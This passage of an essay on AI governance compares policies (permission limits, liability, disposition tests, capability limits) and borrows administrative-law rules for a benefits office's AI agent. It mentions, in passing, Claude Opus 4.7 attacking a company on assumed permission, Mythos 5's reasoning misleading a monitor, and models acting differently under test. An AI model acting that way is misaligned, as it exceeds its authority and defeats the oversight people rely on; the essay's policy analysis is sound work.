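| Policy | Reason if AI is only a tool | Reason if AI may have unintended goals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | People keep the important decisions | A bad tendency can do less damage | Agents may find access nobody gave them |
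| Liability | Those who chose to use AI pay for the harm | Developers have a reason to look for bad tendencies | It comes after the harm, which may be too large to pay for |
| Tests of dispositions | Buyers learn whether the product works as described | Developers may find a bad tendency before release | Models may behave differently when they suspect a test |
| Limits on capability | Misusers get less powerful tools | People can still monitor the system | Limits are hard to define and enforce |

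The two sides agree most about permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor, like their opponents, conclude that AI should not be put in charge of critical systems. The two sides should not disagree much about liability either, because it works whether a harm began with a careless official or a tendency the AI learned. Someone who sees AI as only a tool may think it less urgent to test its dispositions, but a careful buyer would still want those tests, just as an airline wants to know how an aircraft behaves in a storm even though nobody thinks the aircraft has values.

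The main disagreement is over whether to limit AI's capability. If the danger comes from giving AI authority it shouldn't have, a very capable system with few permissions can be safe, and holding it back deprives people of cures and cheaper goods. Narayanan and Kapoor add that trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power. If the danger also comes from tendencies in the AI that people can't detect, capability matters more, because a more capable system is better at getting round the limits on its permissions and may be harder to test.

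*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that combine the two approaches. They would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside each company. They would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and control the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". A defender of the tool view could say the same, but Amodei includes among those choices how carefully developers train a model and how well they can see what is happening inside it.

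Anthropic has started with modest steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks is a significant delay when, as Amodei says, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it leaves little time to learn how to detect unintended tendencies.

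None of the four policies directly addresses gradual disempowerment, because each can succeed in every organisation while people's overall influence declines. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also suggest measuring how much influence people retain across society, and taxing income from AI to support people's participation. Those who see AI as only a tool could accept both proposals, since the problem starts with human decisions to delegate.

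### Rules for delegation

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than the legislators do and may not share their aims. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law, which governs such agencies, could guide delegation to AI. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, is mainly about using AI to govern AI, but the American rules he discusses also suit the benefits office.

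When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. An instruction to decide claims efficiently would be far too vague. The office could instead tell its agent to approve every claimant who meets the legal conditions and to accept any reliable proof of illness. The agent might disobey and still demand hospital letters, but the instruction would give a reviewer a standard for calling that demand wrong.

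Congress must also be explicit about what it is delegating on questions of great importance. Caputo suggests people should set the thresholds for critical risks and the rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely direct and supervise any AI that helps set them. In the benefits office, the agent might decide ordinary claims but have no power to change what counts as a disability.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to a federal agency's own reading of an unclear law that gives it power. A similar rule would stop an AI agent from settling doubts about its own permissions. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because it assumed it had permission, and an agent in that position should have to stop and ask.

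Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision is correct, but they can check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than ones it made up later. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to do this better with AI than courts can with officials, by reading a model's reasoning and studying its internal activity. The written reasoning of Mythos 5 misled a monitor, so the office shouldn't rely on written reasoning alone. It can also give the agent the same claim twice, changing only the letterhead from a hospital's to a family doctor's, and see whether the decision changes. This test is nearly impossible with a human official, who would remember the file.

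Agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and consider public comments on it. If the office had done the same before introducing the agent, a rural doctor would probably have pointed out that most of the practice's patients had no hospital letters. Asking for comments would have cost less than an audit and might have prevented the problem.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide whether a person is owed an extra safeguard. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, how much the safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. The Supreme Court held that George Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits stopped.

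The office could apply the test to the earlier example of 100,000 decisions with 2,000 errors. Reviewers caught 400 errors when they spent thirty seconds on each decision and 1,800 when they spent six minutes. The longer review takes about 9,170 more hours and catches 1,400 more errors, which is about six and a half hours of work for each extra error caught, ignoring any correct decisions that the reviewers overturn. That seems worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs a sick person a year's income, but it might be too much if the error only delayed a payment by a day.

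The comparison with agencies has limits. Agencies consist of people, who can resign in protest, testify to Congress or feel ashamed, and the law relies on this more than its text suggests. An AI system can also make thousands of decisions in the minute before a judge orders it to stop, which an agency can't do.

Even with human agencies, taking power back is hard. Congress can delegate a power with a simple majority and the president's signature, but if a later president vetoes the repeal, Congress needs two thirds of both houses to recover it. Legislators sometimes avoid this by writing an expiry date into the original law, so that the power lapses unless they renew it. The office could do the same by ending the agent's authority after a year, or whenever the developer changes the model, unless a fresh audit supports renewal. This would work only if the office kept enough trained caseworkers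 to take over the agent's work. It would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong, and a manager looking for savings would be tempted to let them go.
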